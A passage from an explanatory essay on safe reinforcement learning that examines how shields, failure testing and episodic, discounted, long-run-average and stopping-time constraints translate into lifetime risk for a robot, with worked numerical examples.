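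The method requires a model of the safety dynamics, meaning the probabilities of all transitions that affect whether the agent enters an unsafe state, but not of the rewards. In a version of Pacman, for example, the model must include how the ghost moves but can omit the coins. Even without the coins, this model had more than 100,000 states. In Pacman and several smaller environments, the shielded learner stayed within the permitted risk throughout training. It also earned more reward than two standard constrained methods, although it sometimes learned more slowly than PPO without a shield.

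Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the safety dynamics are known is a strong assumption. If the designers believe that each step on the ledge has a 0.0001 risk of a fall, they calculate a risk of just under 1% for a 100-step crossing, and a shield with a 1% limit permits it. But if the true risk per step is 0.001, the robot falls on 9.5% of crossings. The researchers suggest that a future version could learn a cautious estimate of the dynamics and update the shield as the estimate improves.

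### Testing for rare failures

A designer who doesn't trust the assumptions behind a theorem can test the finished policy. Lu and Yi's policy-gradient method ends by running the policy on fresh trajectories and accepting it only if the measured violation rate is at least ρ/2 below the limit. With ξ = 1%, ρ = 0.5% and δ = 0.05, this takes about 295,000 trajectories. The test's guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was learned, but it doesn't cover safety during training.

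Far fewer trials are enough if none of them fails. A policy with failure probability p passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so, after n trials without a failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure probability. To show that it is below 1%, a designer needs about 300 trials. To show that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If each trial is a ten-minute delivery, 3 million trials take one robot 57 years.

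A policy that just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target.

Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to follow another closely while keeping a minimum gap. One of their targets was to keep the gap with probability 99.9% over 40 steps (four seconds), which allows a failure probability of 0.1%. At each update, they estimated the probability of keeping the gap from 4,096 simulated trajectories. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.07% if none of these fails, but a single failure raises it to 0.12%, above what the target allows. The algorithm also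 changes the policy after each batch, so the batch isn't an independent test of the new policy.

A model can reduce the number of trials needed if a failure requires several events that are each more common than the failure itself. Suppose a robot falls only if a strong gust and a brake failure coincide. About 3,700 trials for each event, with neither occurring, would establish with 95% confidence overall that each has a probability below one in a thousand. If the two events are independent, these 7,400 trials also establish that the probability of a fall is below one in a million, which would take about 3 million trials to show by testing for falls directly. But the same storm might cause the gust and wet the brakes, and the separate trials would not reveal this.

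## What do episodes, discounting and long-run averages promise over a lifetime?

After testing, a robot may make thousands of trips or work without a break for years. How much harm a safety limit such as 0.01 allows over that lifetime depends on whether the theory divides time into episodes, gives later steps less weight, averages over an endless run, or lets each task end at a random moment.

### Episodes and resets

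Suppose every trip carries a 1% risk of a fall, independently of the other trips. The chance of at least one fall passes 50% on the 69th trip and reaches 63.4% by the 100th, the same as for 100 steps in world A. It keeps rising towards 100% for as long as the robot stays in service. A fleet of 100 robots that make one trip each also has a 63.4% chance of at least one fall.

A company that wants a risk of at most 1% over 100 trips has to keep the risk of each trip to about 0.01%. A single step on the ledge carries ten times that risk. The company also has to know how many trips the robot will make and allow for the confidence error δ, as in the bound δ + Kξ.

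Dividing time into episodes also assumes that harm does not carry over from one episode to the next. Each episode begins from the same starting conditions, with the same transition probabilities, whatever happened in the last one. A fall therefore incurs the penalty the designer assigned to it and has no effect on later episodes. This is roughly right if someone picks the robot up and replaces a wheel. It is wrong if the fall breaks off part of the ledge, which makes later trips more dangerous, or if the robot injures a passer-by, because a reset does not undo the injury.

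The reset may also fail. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) treats this as a separate risk. Its algorithm selects only trajectories that meet a safety limit and allow a reset with at least a chosen probability. This risk accumulates too. If each reset works with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 100 in a row work is 36.6%.

### Discounting as a random end

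Discounted models often have no episodes, so the run never ends. If the designer assigns 1 to the first failure and 0 to everything afterwards, a first failure at step t adds γᵗ to the discounted sum.

With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 459 has a weight of 0.0099, so a policy that is certain to fail at that step still satisfies a limit of 0.01 on the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.999, the same is true of a policy that is certain to fail at step 4,603 or later.

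A constant risk can pass the test as well. On an endless ledge with risk p at every step, the expected discounted cost of a fall is

γp/(1 − γ(1 − p))

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, this is 0.0098, which is within the limit, even though the robot will eventually fall with probability one.

These results make more sense if we read discounting as a random end to the task. Suppose that before each step the task continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ. Let F be the step at which the policy would fail if the task never ended. If F = t, the robot fails only if the task survives t of these draws, which has probability γᵗ. Averaging over F gives

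E[γ^F] = P(failure before the task ends)

where γ^F is 0 if the policy never fails. The draw that ends the task comes, on average, after 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The policy that fails at step 459 is acceptable on this reading because about 99% of tasks end before then.

Moldovan and Abbeel use this device in their work on safe exploration. They multiply every transition probability by γ and send the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to an "end" state. Their robot's random recall is likewise equally likely at every moment.

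The reading is apt if real tasks have the same chance of ending at every step, whatever the robot does. It doesn't apply when the designer chose γ to make learning easier and the robot keeps working regardless. Choosing γ to match the average task length isn't enough to justify it. Suppose every task lasts exactly 500 steps, and the designer sets γ = 0.998 to get a mean life of 500. A policy that is certain to fail at step 490 fails on every task, but its discounted failure cost is only 0.37.

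A discounted limit still bounds the probability of failure early in a run. A failure by step H adds at least γ^H to the discounted cost, so if the discounted failure cost is at most ξ, the probability of failing by step H is at most ξ/γ^H. For γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.01, the bound is 2.7% at step 100 and 20.4% at step 300. From step 459 on, it exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

The random end also requires an expectation over when the task ends. Lu and Yi's chance constraint instead limits the probability that the total discounted cost exceeds a budget, so costs are discounted before the probability is taken. Suppose the budget is 1, γ = 0.99, and a robot that falls incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. If it falls at step 459, its total discounted cost is 0.99⁴⁵⁹/0.01, or 0.992. This is within the budget, so the fall doesn't count as a violation, and the constraint is satisfied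 even if every trajectory ends this way.

### Long-run averages

A long-run average gives every step the same weight. The constraint is

lim (1/T) · E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d

as the number of steps T tends to infinity. The limit d is now a cost per step.

If an unsafe step costs 1 and d = 0.001, the robot may spend on average 1,000 steps per million in unsafe states over the long run. The constraint doesn't restrict when these steps occur. A robot that is unsafe for its first million steps and never again has an average of 0.001 after a billion steps, and the average keeps falling towards zero. Any finite number of unsafe steps therefore has no effect on the long-run average.

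Discounted and long-run average costs can therefore be at opposite extremes. Consider a policy that is safe for 1,000 steps and unsafe at every step after that. With γ = 0.99, the later steps have only 0.004% of the total weight, so the discounted cost is negligible, but the long-run average cost is 1.

The promise changes again if a failure is permanent and the robot pays 1 at every later step. A robot that falls at step F has paid T − F + 1 after T steps, so its average tends to 1. A robot that never falls has an average of 0. Taking the expectation over both cases gives

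expected long-run average cost = P(the robot ever falls)

The limit of 0.001 now means that at most one robot in a thousand ever falls. A fall at step one million counts as much as a fall at step one. No policy can meet this limit if the risk of falling at the next step stays above some fixed positive value after every safe history.

The guarantee therefore depends on how the designer counts failures. The failure flag, which solves the problem for episodes, adds 1 only at the first failure. That single 1 vanishes in a long-run average, so a limit on the average permits certain failure. To limit the lifetime risk, the designer has to count every step the robot spends fallen.

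### Averages over one lifetime

An expected average can also hide differences between robots. Suppose a robot can guard either of two yards. The first gives a reward of 1 per step, but 2 steps in 1,000 are unsafe. The second gives 0.5 per step and is always safe. The robot chooses a yard by flipping a fair coin and stays there forever. Its expected average cost is 0.001, which meets the limit. But half of all such robots end up in the first yard, where their average cost is 0.002 for life.

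A sample-path constraint applies the limit to each lifetime separately:

P(long-run average cost of the trajectory ≤ d) = 1

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) cites two papers on such constraints by Ross and Varadarajan, from 1989 and 1991. The 1989 paper covers the "communicating" case, in which the system can get from any state to any other. If the robot can move between the yards, it can satisfy the constraint by spending half its time in each.

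If failure is permanent and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, any robot that fails has a long-run average cost of 1, which exceeds any limit below 1. The sample-path constraint with such a limit therefore allows only policies under which permanent failure has probability zero. It still permits any finite number of failures from which the robot recovers.

### Learning in a run that never restarts

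Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, study learners that work for T steps without a reset. Their algorithms divide the run into blocks, but at the end of a block the robot simply continues from where it is. They measure violation by

c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T) − Td

This uses the costs the robot actually incurs, whereas most of the episodic bounds use each policy's expected cost. Safe steps still offset unsafe ones.

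The results depend on how easily the system can recover from its past. Chen and colleagues consider two assumptions:

- In an ergodic MDP, the robot eventually visits every state under every policy that depends only on the current state, and the influence of its starting point fades.
- In a weakly communicating MDP, some policy can take the robot from any state to any other, apart from states that it leaves for good under every policy.

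For ergodic MDPs, their algorithm has regret of order √T and a violation that doesn't grow with T. It targets a level slightly below the limit, so that staying under the limit later offsets early violations. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) had bounded both regret and violation by order T^(2/3).

The ergodic assumption is strange for safety. If the MDP contains a pit, the robot keeps falling into it under every policy and always gets out, so a constraint can only limit how often it falls.

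For weakly communicating MDPs, Chen and colleagues give a linear-programming algorithm whose regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3). A second version reduces both to order √T, but nobody knows how to solve its optimisation problem efficiently. Over a million steps with d = 0.001, the limit allows 1,000 unsafe steps. Ignoring constants, a violation of order T^(2/3) adds 10,000 and one of order √T adds 1,000.

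A simple policy may be unable to reach the best average. Suppose the guard robot starts inside the first yard, and walking to the other yard takes ten steps with no reward. Ideally, it spends half its time in each yard, for an average reward of 0.75. A policy that depends only on the robot's position has to leave each yard at random. If it leaves with probability 0.001 per step, it averages about 0.743, and with probability 0.0001 it averages about 0.749. No such policy can reach 0.75, because a robot that keeps switching yards spends some of its time walking.

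Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that the penalty method still works despite this gap. The set of long-run visit frequencies that such policies can achieve lacks only some points on its boundary, such as spending half the time in each yard and no time walking. Such policies can get arbitrarily close to the missing points, so linear programming still gives the best value, and some fixed penalty per unit of cost reproduces it. Using this result, they obtain regret and violation of order T^(2/3) when transitions are linear in known features, compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier efficient method.

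### A penalty that depends on the overdraft

In September 2026, the first efficient algorithm with regret and violation of order √T for weakly communicating problems with finitely many states appeared. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add a running balance z to the state. It starts at 0 and changes by c − d at each step, so a positive z means that the robot has exceeded the limit so far. The learner then maximises a modified reward, with no separate constraint:

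r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Here z′ is the balance after the step. The function Φ is zero while z is negative, rises slowly at first when z becomes positive, and then climbs in a straight line with slope Λ:

- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

With Λ = 2 and W = 10, each further unit of cost lowers the robot's modified reward by about 1 when its balance is 5 and by 2 when its balance is 20. When we add up the modified rewards over the run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel. The total is the ordinary reward minus Φ of the final balance, so the penalty depends only on the overdraft at the end.

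In the usual penalty method, each change in the penalty weight alters the reward the learner plans for. Here the weight is a fixed function of z, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. It also knows exactly how z changes and only has to learn the original transition probabilities. Sootla and colleagues' safety budget uses a similar variable but sets an unlimited penalty for going over budget. The bounded slope Λ lets this learner exceed the limit for a while and then recover.

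The balance also lets the robot use earlier safe steps to offset later unsafe ones. After a million safe steps with d = 0.001, z is −1,000, and the robot can then spend about 1,000 steps in a row in unsafe states without penalty.

"Efficient" here means that the number of operations grows as a power of the problem size, S²AT^(5/2). With S = 100, A = 4 and T = 1,000,000, that is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or more than a year on a computer that performs a trillion per second. The algorithm also requires as input the margin by which some policy can stay below the limit, and it assumes that there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. That assumption fails for the guard robot that starts inside a yard.

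### When a mistake may be permanent

None of these theorems gives the lifetime limit that a permanent failure would require. Suppose the robot can never leave the "fallen" state. If it will eventually fall under every policy, the MDP is weakly communicating, but every policy has an average cost of 1, which exceeds the limit. If it can avoid falling forever, the MDP has two regions and the robot can't return from one to the other, so the MDP isn't weakly communicating. Yu, Baek and Lee leave open whether their duality result extends to such problems.

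This restriction reflects a real obstacle to learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent disaster, and the learner has no way to tell them apart. It may miss the reward forever if it tries neither, but trying one risks a disaster from which it can't recover.

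Some theorems avoid the problem by redefining regret to compare the learner only with what is still possible after its earlier mistakes. A robot at the bottom of a cliff then has no regret if it does as well as it can from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* instead lets the learner ask a mentor, which replaces the assumption of resets or reversible actions with the assumption that help is available.

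*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) also does without a mentor. In its bandit model, a single action can have unlimited expected regret, and the learner may abstain. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the regret of its cautious algorithm grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Because actions in a bandit don't affect later states, the result doesn't cover a harmless first step onto ice that leads to a pit later.

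### Tasks that end when the robot arrives

Many tasks do end, but not after a fixed number of steps. A delivery ends when the robot reaches the door. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, limit the probability of visiting a forbidden state before reaching a goal state:

P(the robot enters a forbidden state before it reaches the goal) ≤ ξ

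The permitted probability of failure is p. Each step adds the chance that the next state is forbidden to a running sum, which stops at the goal or the first failure. The expected total equals the actual probability of failure, so if the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best policy that keeps it within p, as it can for other expected-cost constraints.

A learner has to estimate these probabilities. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, use the following procedure before each task:

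1. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes a confidence interval for each.
2. It looks for the policy with the lowest task cost, using optimistic estimates of that cost. For safety it is cautious, and adds three times the total width of the relevant intervals to each estimated chance of entering a forbidden state.
3. If some policy still meets the limit ξ, it uses the best one for the whole task. Otherwise it falls back on a baseline policy.

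With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the data, every policy that the learner uses has a failure probability of at most ξ.

The baseline comes from a union bound over the task. The learner must know an upper bound T_max on the length of any task. In every state next to danger, it must also know an action whose immediate risk is at most ξ/T_max. For ξ = 0.01 and T_max = 1,000, that limit is one in 100,000, a hundredth of the risk of a step on the ledge. The 2024 version required an action with no immediate risk.

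Both papers infer the bound T_max from the assumption that tasks end in finite time, but that assumption doesn't guarantee a bound. A robot that moves forward with probability 1/2 at each step, and otherwise stays where it is, reaches the door with probability one, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. The random end time in the discounted model has no upper bound either. A designer could stop every task after T_max steps, but would then have to make sure that stopping is safe.

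The 2024 model ends the task at the first failure. In the 2026 model, the robot can leave a forbidden state and continue to the goal, but the safety limit still counts only the first visit. The later paper also adds an entropy term, which rewards policies that spread their choices over more actions. Without it, a small change in the data can make the linear program produce a very different policy. The term removes a factor of at least 1/ξ from the regret bound, or 100 for a 1% limit. In a five-state simulation, both versions of the algorithm stayed within the safety limit, but this was a weak test of safety because the limit allowed a 50% chance of failure.

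The risk of each task still accumulates over repeated tasks, as it does over trips.

| Time model | What is limited | What a late failure counts for | What remains unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with resets | Expected cost or failure probability of each episode | As much as an early one in the same episode | Number of failures over a growing number of episodes |
| Discounting | Expected discounted cost; for a single charge of 1, the probability of failing before a random end | γᵗ at step t | Failures long after the mean life of 1/(1 − γ) steps |
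| Long-run average | Cost per step; for a permanent failure charged at every later step, the probability of ever failing | Nothing if it is charged once; as much as an early one if it is permanent and charged at every later step | Total number of recoverable failures |
| Random stopping time | Probability of entering a forbidden state before the goal | As much as an early one, if it is the first and comes before the goal | Further harm after the first failure, and failures over repeated tasks |
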